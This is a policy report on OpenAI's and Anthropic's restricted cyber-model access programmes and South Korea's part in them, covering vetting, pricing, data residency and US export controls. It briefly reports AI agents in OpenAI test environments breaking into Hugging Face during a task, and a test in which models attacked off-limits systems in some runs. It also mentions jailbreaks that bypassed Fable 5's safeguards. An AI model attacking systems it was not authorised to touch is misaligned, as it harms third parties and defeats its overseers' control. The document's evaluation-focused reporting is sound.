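OpenAI's argument for wide access depends on defenders fixing flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI offered some support for this argument in the summer, when it said that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. It added that this advantage might shrink as models improve.

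Cyber models have found flaws that were later patched. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web page code. They reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. An early research campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. Mozilla has since fixed many of them. These finds are impressive because developers and researchers had been checking Firefox for years.

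The results for Linux, the system that runs many of the world's servers, are less reassuring. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in its core, 588 of them previously unknown, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). That was more than five times as many as a study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced in July. Each exploit could give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. The figure doesn't show how many of the flaws have been patched. If the models find flaws faster than people can fix them, the list of unpatched flaws grows and becomes valuable to steal.

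These figures do not measure the access programme, because they come from OpenAI or researchers working with its models and exclude patches by the thousands of outside users that TAC was supposed to reach. The nearest thing to evidence from a member is a statement by the security company SpecterOps, published by OpenAI, that GPT-5.6-Cyber did in under a day what earlier models had not managed in weeks. A proper test would compare how quickly similar organisations with and without access patch their systems. Some security experts also doubt that counts of flaws mean much, because many flaws that AI tools report are already known or hard to exploit, as Axios noted in April.

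### Stolen accounts, misjudged applicants and a private gatekeeper

A thief who takes over an approved account can use the model without passing any checks. OpenAI guards against this with the hardware keys and, for GPT-6 Cyber, by accepting requests from other companies' software only over approved networks unless it agrees otherwise. These measures make a stolen password of little use, but they offer less protection against an employee who misuses a genuine account or an intruder who already controls the employee's computer. OpenAI then has to detect the misuse from the requests themselves, which is difficult because legitimate attack simulations look much the same.

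OpenAI can also approve people who go on to misuse its models. Identity documents don't show what applicants intend to do, and applicants describe their own work and skills. OpenAI admits on the application page that its checks cannot stop all misuse, but it argues that they reduce the risk substantially when combined with its other safeguards. That is plausible, since most criminals would rather not give their real names. But OpenAI has not published how many approved users it later removed, so outsiders cannot judge how often it approves the wrong people.

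A rejected applicant can also try to jailbreak the public model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. This matters more now that Astra is nearly as capable as GPT-6 Cyber. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on any request. It promised to continue the search and fix any jailbreaks that people report. This search makes jailbreaks rarer but cannot prove that none remain.

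The model itself can also pose a risk. In July, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a task. Vetting would not have prevented this, since the user was OpenAI. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, and it trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised, as its *GPT‑6 Cyber* explains.

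OpenAI also built a test that gives the model a difficult assignment and puts other systems within reach that are easy to break into but off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of them in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%, and in none when it also had safety instructions, as Riley reported. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about, and the model may behave less well in situations less like that incident.

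A foreign government's most important objection is that a private company decides who may use the best tools to defend themselves. OpenAI's cyber researcher Fouad Matin argued in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI meant this as a case for admitting more users than Anthropic does, but it still sets the criteria, reviews the applications and can end access at will, and its terms describe no appeal. OpenAI also responds to this objection with subsidies for essential services and a promise to let governments help decide which sectors come first, which widen access but don't give anyone outside the company a right to it.

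An ally's access to a new OpenAI model can also depend on the US government. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in June, it began with a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). This was a month after South Korea had joined GTAC, and general release was to follow within weeks.

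## The Korea Cyber Action Plan and who has received access

The Korea Cyber Action Plan has three parts: briefings and demonstrations for officials, access to OpenAI's cyber models for the government and public bodies, and access for large companies in important industries. KISA, the network security agency, was testing one of the models by 12 June 2026. On 8 September, Samsung SDS announced it had become the first Korean pilot partner. By early December, neither organization appeared to have published results.

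### What the plan contains

OpenAI released the plan as an official statement in Korean, which MLex summarised the same day. There does not seem to be a more detailed document behind it, whereas OpenAI's general cyber plan of April is a full policy paper. Press reports of the statement mention no deadline, budget or number of institutions, so it is hard to hold OpenAI to anything more specific than the plan's three parts.

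OpenAI began the first part of the plan before announcing it. Sasha Baker's audience at a demonstration on 18 May included officials from KISA, MSIT, the presidential AI committee, the financial regulator and the foreign and interior ministries, according to DigitalToday. Most of these bodies would have a use for such a model. For example, the interior ministry looks after much of the government's computing, and the financial regulator oversees the banks. Attending the demonstration did not in itself give these officials access to the model.

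The second part is the government track, GTAC. The third extends the private track, TAC, to companies in industries such as energy, finance and telecommunications, the examples Bizhankook gives. This part had also started earlier. On 8 May Lee Jong-hyeok, who heads MSIT's information security industry division, confirmed that companies and institutions in South Korea were already in TAC. Lee would not say how many or whether they included government agencies, according to DigitalToday.

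OpenAI also has a broader aim of strengthening security from the software design stage, instead of only finding and patching flaws afterwards, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Partners with Korean Government to Launch "Korea Cyber Action Plan"*. None of the three parts does this directly. A company with access could run the models on its code as programmers write it, but it could also use them only on old systems.

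### South Korea's place in the government track

GTAC stands for Government Trusted Access for Cyber in OpenAI's own terms, which cover approved users and what they may do with their access. Some translated press reports get the programme's abbreviations wrong. Asia Business Daily calls GTAC the "Government & Trust Agency Collaboration", and Financial News' *OpenAI, as a Korean partner, helps build cybersecurity systems* (2026) turns TAC into the "Trust Anchor Certificate Program". DigitalToday gets the name right but describes GTAC as a consultative body. A consultative body would give South Korea some say in how OpenAI runs the programme, whereas GTAC gives its members the use of a product under OpenAI's conditions.

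OpenAI briefed American agencies and their closest allies on the models first. On 21 April it showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 cyber defence specialists from across the US federal government. Around the same time it briefed the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). At the time, government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. By late May OpenAI had a separate procedure for them because, Kwon said in Seoul, public institutions often have different requirements.

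South Korea and Japan joined GTAC at the same time, after the United States and Canada, so some reports call South Korea the third country in GTAC and others count four members. South Korea's lead over other allies was probably short, since European countries were already discussing membership on 27 May. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program 'Daybreak'* reports that by 23 June OpenAI had set up some form of cyber cooperation with Australia, France, Germany and EU institutions, but does not specify whether these arrangements included GTAC access.

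MSIT made the agreement and KISA does the practical work. The authorisation process was still unfinished on 27 May, though Kwon had said access was close to being finalised. He said Korean personnel could use the tools as soon as the process was complete, and he expected results "fairly quickly", according to Korea JoongAng Daily. He also said GTAC would always supply the latest models rather than one particular model. This was the most valuable promise to a government that he made that day, but problems with it soon arose.

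### What access costs

Members of both tracks pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI's sales staff negotiate the price with each customer, so the cost to KISA is not public. The list price of GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model, gives a rough idea. It is $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. For a government system with 10 million tokens of source code, one reading and a long analysis would cost:

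10 million tokens read × $20 per million = $200

1 million tokens written × $100 per million = $100

A single check costs $300, far less than a week of a security expert's time, but an AI agent searching for flaws goes over the same code repeatedly. Fifty passes would cost $15,000, and at that rate a ministry with 200 systems of this size would pay $3 million to check them all. These workloads are made up, and a large customer may pay less than the list price. They show why paying by use is awkward for a public body, which usually has to fix its budget before it knows how long a search will take.

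### Storing data in South Korea and running the model there

When an agency asks a model to check some code, its data pass through three stages:

1. The request travels over an encrypted connection to the data centre where the model runs.
2. The processors there decrypt the code, because the model has to read it, and produce an answer.
3. OpenAI may keep a copy of the request and the answer.

Data residency applies to the third stage and keeps the stored copy in South Korea. Inference residency applies to the second stage and means the model runs on computers there. A customer can have data residency without inference residency, in which case its code goes abroad for processing and the copy returns to South Korea for storage.

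Kwon's answer in May did not clearly distinguish between storing data in South Korea and processing it there. Korea JoongAng Daily quoted him in English as saying that with data residency, "when data is processed, it stays within the country". Bizhankook understood him to mean that OpenAI processes the data in South Korea. DigitalToday reported him as saying that processed data remain in the country, which could refer to storage alone.

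Comments in September by Kim Kyunghoon, the head of OpenAI's Korean office, support the narrower reading. Kim told reporters that OpenAI was preparing to offer inference residency and was working with local partners to find the processors and cloud services for it, but gave no date. "Once the infrastructure is ready, we expect to be able to provide inference locally", Kim said, according to the Korea Times' *AI agents take on bigger share of work at Korean firms* (2026). OpenAI would have had little need to prepare this if it had already been running the models in South Korea in May. Kwon was most likely describing where OpenAI stores data, and OpenAI probably still processed Korean customers' requests abroad.

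| Arrangement | Where OpenAI keeps the copy | Where the model runs | Offered to Korean customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data residency | South Korea | Possibly abroad | Yes, since before May 2026 |
| No storage | Nowhere | Possibly abroad | To some customers |
| Inference residency | Depends on the storage option | South Korea | In preparation in September 2026 |

The no-storage option that Kwon mentioned also covers only the third stage. It helps by removing the copy that a thief could steal months later, but the model still has to process the code. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to check for misuse, since those checks include reviewing members' past activity. OpenAI seems to have tried to address this for GPT-6 Cyber by requiring customers who use it without data retention to switch on a feature called Private Safety Processing. The name suggests that some safety checks continue even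 though OpenAI keeps no ordinary record, but a cautious agency would want to know what the feature examines and who can see the output.

The model's answer may be more sensitive for a public body than the source code it submits. The code can contain internal server addresses or passwords that a programmer forgot to remove, while the answer may list unpatched flaws with instructions for exploiting them. Data residency would keep the stored copy of both inside South Korea, and the no-storage option would leave no copy to steal. Under either arrangement, the body would still have to decide whether it may send the code to a computer abroad. Korea JoongAng Daily notes that Korean law strictly limits the transfer of personal data out of the country. Source code usually contains little of it, but the test files and logs that come with the code often contain personal data.

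An agency can avoid much of this by starting with open-source software, whose code is already public, so only the findings need protection. The agency can also remove passwords and personal data before sending its own code. Neither method helps much with the control software of a power station or a bank's payment system, where the code is secret and the model may need to analyze how all the parts fit together.

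Even with inference residency, OpenAI would still operate the model, set the terms and decide who could use it. A government that wanted to keep information about attacks entirely to itself would need a model it could run independently, which is the reason the National AI Strategy Committee gave for wanting a Korean one.

### KISA's tests and the wait for newer models

Whether the plan has been carried out depends on whether the standard is an announcement, a working account or a published result. Most of the Korean participants have not visibly got past the first or second of these stages.

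| Participant | Announced | Working access | Published results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KISA | 26–27 May | Yes, by 12 June | None known |
| Ministries that saw the demonstrations | 27 May, as part of the government track | Not confirmed | None known |
| Samsung SDS | 8 September | Pilot partner; start of use not reported | None known |
| Five or more further partners, as planned | 9 September | Not confirmed as a group | None known |
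| AIM Intelligence, a Korean AI security company | 23 October | Linking its own tool to Daybreak | A new testing service, but no findings |

KISA began testing about two weeks after South Korea joined GTAC, according to Edaily's *KISA, GPT-5.5 사이버 테스트…AI 보안 대응 산업화 시동* (2026). The agency was using GPT-5.5-Cyber, so OpenAI had admitted it to the small group with the fewest restrictions rather than giving it only ordinary GPT-5.5 with lighter screening.

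KISA wanted to find out whether the model could help identify and respond to real threats, so that the agency could advise the Korean IT industry. DigitalToday reported that, if the tests went well, KISA planned to use the model to check software, including open-source code, and to inspect important infrastructure. A separate pilot programme and red-team exercises were also possible. A KISA official said the agency was testing how far it could use the model "within the role assigned to KISA".

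Before it received OpenAI's model, KISA used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to carry out a simulated attack on a Korean company, with the company's cooperation, and found seven vulnerabilities. MSIT then called an urgent meeting of security chiefs from major companies and gave out guidelines for chief executives on preparing for AI-based attacks. The exercise shows that KISA can get useful results from an AI model and that the ministry acts on what it learns, but it is not evidence that access to OpenAI's models has made South Korea safer.

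OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, within a month of Kwon's promise of the latest models. MSIT could not get the model, despite having joined GTAC, according to Ko (2026), in *US tightens AI export controls, extending restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. Ko links the restriction to an executive order President Trump signed that month, which requires government approval before companies release AI models. The ministry said it was following the procedures under the order and was still in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic.

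OpenAI could not have kept its promise alone, since the decision also lay with Washington. In the remarks the press reported, Kwon made the promise without mentioning this condition, which a foreign government would need to know about. Even a few weeks' delay can be serious with cyber models, because a new model may find flaws that the old one missed, and defenders who have it will start looking for them before those who don't.

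The gap seems to have closed by the end of the summer. 박 reported that Kim Kyunghoon spoke on 9 September of extending the Blue and Red tiers of Daybreak, which offer models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, from the government and KISA to private companies. This implies that KISA already had access to at least one of these tiers, but does not confirm which models it was using. Kim also said OpenAI was working with several other government bodies and would keep trying to get the newest models to the Korean government quickly. Kim did not name those bodies, so it is unclear whether any of the ministries at Baker's demonstration have their own accounts.

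In November, the first Red customers to receive GPT-6 Cyber each needed separate approval for the model. OpenAI has not said whether KISA was one of them.

### What KISA may test

In September KISA announced a pilot in which AI agents play the attacker in its training exercises for companies. Until then, human hackers working for the defenders had searched for weaknesses by hand. GPT-5.5-Cyber was built for similar work, but Money Today's *AI agent takes on hacker role… KISA deploys it for first time* (2026) does not name the model behind the agents. It may not be OpenAI's, since KISA had already used one of Anthropic's models for a simulated attack.

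A security alert the following month showed a limit on KISA's oversight of public systems that no AI model can remove. On 22 October the government raised its cyber alert level because of a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language many websites use, and urged organisations to update immediately. The next day a member of parliament, Han Jun-ho, asked how many public systems ran vulnerable versions and how many had been patched. KISA's president, Lee Sang-jung, did not know. Lee believed that most public administrative bodies did not use PHP, but said that under current rules KISA was not in a position to scan their systems, according to 안 (2026), in *KISA "PHP 취약 버전 사용 현황, 아직 파악 못 해"*.

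Eight days earlier, Lee had told the same committee that the arrival of Mythos in April had shown how real the threat of AI-assisted hacking could become (방, 2026, *KISA 원장 "AI 대전환 맞아 새로운 보안 위협 직면"*). KISA therefore understood the danger and had one of the best tools for finding flaws, but it lacked the authority to look for them across the public sector. OpenAI's terms also limit members to testing systems they own or have permission to test. KISA's access to GPT-5.5-Cyber is therefore of little use to a ministry that has not given the agency permission to test its systems.

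Within these limits, KISA could still search PHP's open-source code for flaws and warn everyone who uses it, and it could help any organization that asks. But finding a flaw in PHP doesn't tell the government which of its own servers are exposed, which is what parliament wanted to know in October. A list of which systems run which software would have answered Han's question without AI. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon promised a plan covering all ministries. Giving KISA new powers, or requiring public bodies to report what software they run, would probably make KISA's access to OpenAI's models more useful than another model upgrade would.

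### Samsung SDS and the companies that followed

Samsung SDS said on 8 September that it was the first Korean company to join Daybreak as a pilot partner. It can't have been the first in South Korea to use TAC, because MSIT had confirmed other Korean members in May. Being a pilot partner probably means a closer arrangement than ordinary membership. According to 안, Kim said that Samsung SDS and other Samsung companies would be the first to use the cyber models, and that OpenAI expected to serve more companies if this stage went well.

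Samsung SDS is a sensible choice for a pilot because it runs IT systems for other businesses and could apply what it learns to many networks. Companies in its own group can also give it permission to test theirs. But Samsung SDS has far more security staff than most organisations, so the first results, if Samsung publishes any, would be a poor guide to how a regional hospital or a small parts maker would cope with the same tool.

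Kim announced on 9 September that OpenAI next planned to select five or more Korean companies as Daybreak partners. Being selected would not necessarily mean that a company was using the models. On 16 October, OpenAI told about 60 security chiefs and other executives at a hotel in Seoul that a good number of major Korean companies had adopted Daybreak or were considering it, as 김 (2026) reported in *AI로 빨라지는 사이버 공격…오픈AI, 국내 기업에 대응 전략 제시*. Because that statement grouped adopters with companies still considering Daybreak, it also left unclear how many were using the models.

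At the same meeting, OpenAI explained how companies would use Daybreak. The service combines OpenAI's models with its coding tool Codex and Codex Security, and connects them to a company's existing security software. It searches the company's code for flaws, tests in a controlled environment whether an attacker could exploit them, suggests a fix, and then checks the repaired code. The company's staff decide whether to make the change. OpenAI advised companies to decide in advance which data and systems the AI may access, and to have people review important changes.

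OpenAI argued there that defenders have an advantage over attackers because they can give the AI their own code and details of how their systems work. This holds for a company that wrote its software and keeps good records, but less so for one that bought its systems from a dozen suppliers and has no right to see the code. To use this advantage, a Korean company without inference residency would also have to send its most revealing material to a computer that is probably abroad.

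AIM Intelligence joined on 23 October as what OpenAI calls a select partner. The company connected Stinger, its tool for simulating attacks on AI systems, with Daybreak and introduced a security testing service, according to *에임인텔리전스, 오픈AI와 사이버보안 협력 확대* (방, 2026). Products made through OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* could reach Korean firms that would never apply for access themselves. But neither AIM Intelligence nor Samsung SDS is in energy, finance or telecoms, the industries the plan was meant to protect.

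In October, OpenAI told the executives to judge their security by how long it takes to remove a risk and whether anyone has verified the fix, rather than by how many flaws they find. This is a good standard for the Korea Cyber Action Plan too. KISA and Samsung SDS could each publish the time between finding a flaw and confirming its repair, for the periods before and after they received the models, without revealing which systems were affected.

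## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and South Korea's attempt to join

No South Korean organisation belonged to Project Glasswing when Kwon spoke in Seoul on 27 May 2026. A week later, MSIT confirmed that KISA had joined. The Korean members had not made much use of the programme by 12 June, when the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. It lifted the ban on 30 June, but neither Anthropic nor MSIT appears to have announced when the Korean members received the newer model.

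### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

Anthropic launched the programme on 7 April with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model is general-purpose, and its ability to find flaws comes from its programming and reasoning skills, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

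Early on, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. It found nearly all of the first flaws without human guidance.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it had no reliable way to stop people from using it for attacks. It wanted the makers of the most important software to have a head start before other companies built similar models. Project Glasswing members were to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic paid for the early work with up to $100 million in usage credits.

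On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, about twice the population of South Korea. That scale was not a formal entry rule, but a programme that selects members with this kind of reach will favour Samsung's chips over the software of a Korean hospital or tax office.

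### More flaws than people can fix

By 22 May, the first 50 or so members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives that total but not the total number fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

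Anthropic published more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

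About nine in ten of the flaws the model reported were real, but it often overrated their severity. Of the reported flaws, 14% had a patch. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports of flaws of every severity, or about 6%. Both rates understate what maintainers will eventually fix, because many reports were only weeks old and some maintainers patch without announcing it. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

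Companies can often repair their own code faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source projects' usual reliance on volunteers and a slower process for reporting flaws.

### Alarm in Seoul

On 14 April, within a week of the launch, MSIT asked the security chiefs of about 30,000 companies to check their defences, DigitalToday reported. Later that month Lee Juhee, a member of parliament for the ruling Democratic Party, asked whether the country's security system would work against threats like Mythos. Lee wanted a national strategy with its own budget and staff. Critics warned that countries outside Glasswing could be fully exposed to AI-driven hacking, according to The Asia Business Daily's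 *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*.

The South Korean government was already trying to join Project Glasswing. It held talks with Anthropic in May, and a ministry official expected a memorandum to take shape once the company opened its Korean office in June. But the talks seemed to have stalled by 27 May. Korea JoongAng Daily wrote that the US government reportedly had considerable influence over membership, so persuading Anthropic might not be enough.

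South Korea's own rules were also a barrier. Financial companies there have to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, which makes it hard for a bank to use an AI model in an outside data centre. The Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, discussed Mythos with bank security chiefs on 22 May and announced that it would ease the rule, according to its *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026). It extended the exemption to more kinds of financial firm in September. Without these changes, a Korean bank could have joined Glasswing and still been unable to use the model on its most important systems.

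On 29 May the government announced a joint response with the private sector that did not depend on getting access to Mythos. The presidential National Security Office would lead the emergency response to break-ins and the sharing of information about vulnerabilities found by AI. MSIT would run a central situation room, and other ministries would run rooms for the industries they oversee, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. The government also planned to manage information about flaws and patches centrally and to give companies more technical help.

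This was a sensible answer to the shortage of patches, because a company can install a fix without access to the model that found the flaw. But the plan was for the private sector, so it would not have given KISA the list of vulnerable public systems that parliament asked for in October.

### Admission, and a ban nine days later

MSIT announced KISA's admission on 3 June, a day after Anthropic expanded the programme. Press reports also named Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom as participants. Only SK Telecom confirmed that it had joined, while Samsung told Herald Business it could not confirm its participation. The ministry planned to have KISA help major companies and institutions inspect their systems with AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government and Corporations Secure Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos'*.

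SK Telecom lost its access within days. The White House asked Anthropic to remove the company over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied at once, according to a Wired report cited in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom denied the ties. It earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there, although it still held a small stake in a joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom. Tom's Hardware suggests the concern was about the wider SK group, which has large Chinese interests. That would not explain why the White House singled out SK Telecom, since SK hynix belongs to the same group and joined at the same time.

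On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public received Claude Fable 5, which blocks most security work, and a few Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

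Accounts differ on the reason for the order. Anthropic attributes it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify vulnerabilities. The Washington Post reported that the government had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more and took several days to name them. Officials found a Korean telecom company among the additions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. Both accounts may be partly right. The administration had reportedly been considering export controls for weeks, so the dispute over the added organisations could have made it more willing to issue an order, and the Amazon report could then have triggered it.

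The ban did little immediate damage in South Korea because the Korean companies were not yet actively using the model. It did not formally cover the older Mythos Preview. Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept access to that version, according to Outlook Business, which cited Bloomberg. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had been invited but did not get access. It is unclear whether KISA kept access.

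The agreement with OpenAI gave KISA an alternative, since the agency was already testing GPT-5.5-Cyber by the day of the ban. But two weeks later, US restrictions also kept GPT-5.6 from the ministry. A second American supplier protects South Korea if one company changes its policy, but offers much less protection against a decision by the US government. In July the science minister announced a Korean security model, citing the need for stronger defences, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026).

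### What Korean organisations could use after June

About 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing access for international members with the US government, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The next day it said that access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was restored, but did not say whether this included members abroad.

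Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June, during the ban, and signed a memorandum with MSIT. It named SK Telecom as one of its local partners despite the dispute over Mythos.

Korean companies have since gained other ways to use the technology. From 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much safer than direct access. A dishonest customer could still learn where a flaw is, but would have to write the exploit some other way.

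On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger programme that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access. Existing Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access. A Korean company no longer has to wait for an invitation, though it still needs Anthropic's approval.

### The two programmes compared

| | Glasswing and its successor | OpenAI's trusted access |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 52 reported on 27 May; about 200 after the expansion of 2 June | Hundreds of teams and thousands of individuals planned in April |
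| Countries | More than 15 among the members added on 2 June | Four in the government track on 27 May |
| Korean members | KISA on 3 June; reportedly also Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and, briefly, SK Telecom | KISA on 26 May; Samsung SDS as pilot partner on 8 September |
| Vetting | Anthropic chose members and set security requirements in June; open to applications since 6 October | Applications and identity checks in May; two tiers since 10 August |
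| Model | Mythos Preview in April; Mythos 5.2 in November | GPT-5.5-Cyber in May; GPT-6 Cyber in November |
| Price per million tokens, read and written | $25 and $125 in April, once credits ran out; $8 and $40 in November | Individually negotiated in May; list price of $20 and $100 for GPT-6 Cyber in November |

OpenAI said in May that it would open its programme to more countries and institutions than Anthropic, according to DigitalToday. Within a week, Glasswing had members in more countries than OpenAI's government track did, though this excludes companies that used the private track in other countries. OpenAI's plans still covered far more users.

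Anthropic's price has fallen below OpenAI's. Reading 10 million tokens of code and writing 1 million tokens of analysis would have cost $375 with Mythos Preview. The same work costs $120 with Mythos 5.2 and $300 with GPT-6 Cyber, at list prices. One model may need more passes than the other to find the same flaws, so a buyer would have to test both on its own code to compare their total cost.

The models' skill is harder to compare because each company's models were tested on different tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 76.3% for the new model and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on a test of cyberattack scenarios, but the gap is weak evidence of which is better.

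The programmes have become more alike since May. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) already described a shared strategy of selective access. Both companies now accept applications, offer several levels of access and put their models inside other security products.

### Wide or narrow access

Supporters of wide access argue that attackers will get these tools anyway, and Anthropic largely agrees. In June it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools. It has disagreed with OpenAI mostly about how quickly to give them that access.

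Some evidence suggests that the tools are spreading. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the export controls, arguing that models like Mythos "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report showed that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. But those flaws were simple, so the tests do not show that Kimi could match Mythos on a difficult target.

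Countries excluded from Glasswing face a real danger, but it varies by software. South Korea uses Linux and Firefox, as other countries do, and benefits when a Glasswing member fixes them. Software used only in Korea gets no such help, and a programme focused on systems that serve 100 million people is unlikely to cover it. This is the best argument for admitting a body like KISA, which could examine domestic software that foreign members have no reason to check.

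The first argument for narrow access is that each new user adds risk. Suppose every member had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200 and over 99% with 5,000. The rate is invented and real members differ, but anyone running a programme with thousands of users has to assume that attackers will get into some accounts.

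A stolen account does more harm when the thief has no comparable model to use instead. In April, when few models came close to Mythos Preview, a stolen account would have done a great deal of harm. As public models improve, the thief gains less of an advantage, and the case for keeping the group small weakens. Strict vetting therefore makes most sense in the first months after a large jump in model ability, which is also when defenders outside the group are most exposed.

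The shortage of patches is a better reason to limit reports about open-source code than to restrict access. More users searching open-source code would send more reports to volunteers who are already overloaded. But a company searching its own code does not add to their work, and the results from Claude Security suggest that such companies can fix many flaws quickly. A programme could admit these companies freely and still limit how many open-source reports its members send. It would also need to keep its list of unreported flaws secure. In May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws to maintainers.

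### Kwon's claim about computing capacity

Kwon told reporters in May that OpenAI's computing capacity made "broader access than Glasswing" possible, but he gave no figures. The claim may have been true that spring, when Mythos Preview was expensive and Anthropic was rationing it. But the reason Anthropic gave for keeping the group small was a lack of adequate safeguards, not of computing capacity.

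Anthropic's next release supports its explanation. Thirteen days after Kwon spoke, the company released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, to the general public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put Fable 5's reach at hundreds of millions of people. A company that can serve so many people could also have served a few thousand security teams. By June, at least, safeguards and Washington's approval were limiting Glasswing more than a shortage of processors was.

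OpenAI has had shortages too, including one that led it to close its most expensive ChatGPT plan to new subscribers in September. Extra capacity would help if approved defenders were waiting for processors or hitting usage limits, but neither company publishes how many are.

### Evidence that could settle the argument

Organisations reported 1,236 cyber breaches to KISA in the first half of 2026, 19.5% more than a year earlier but 8.4% fewer than in the previous six months, according to MLex's *South Korea sees sharp rise in cyber-breach reports* (2026). Large breaches in 2025 had made companies more aware of the need to report, so the figures reflect changes in reporting as well as in crime.

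The interruption in June may offer a better test, because some American members regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June while members abroad were still waiting. Anthropic could compare how quickly similar organisations in the two groups fixed serious flaws over the following months. If the American members were no faster, the delay did the others little harm, and the case for admitting everyone quickly would be weaker.

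Investigators would also need to find out which models attackers use. If most AI-assisted attacks rely on public or freely downloadable models, keeping defenders out of restricted programmes does little to stop criminals. If attackers often use stolen or wrongly approved accounts, each company should tighten its checks before admitting more users. Anthropic and OpenAI could help by publishing how many accounts they have approved, how many they have removed for misuse, and how long they took to notice it.

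## South Korea's own AI models

South Korea is paying for its own AI models while its agencies and companies use American ones. The government runs a competition to build general-purpose models. It has also commissioned a free chatbot for all 51 million residents and a security model to defend Korean networks. By early December 2026, the competition had produced four working models, all well behind the best American one. The chatbot was due on 15 December. The security model was due in July 2027, about half a year later than the science minister had promised.

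### How the government picks its national models

The science ministry, MSIT, started the national foundation model programme in 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many tasks. Teams led by Korean companies compete in rounds. The ministry supplies them with AI processors and eliminates some teams as the competition proceeds.

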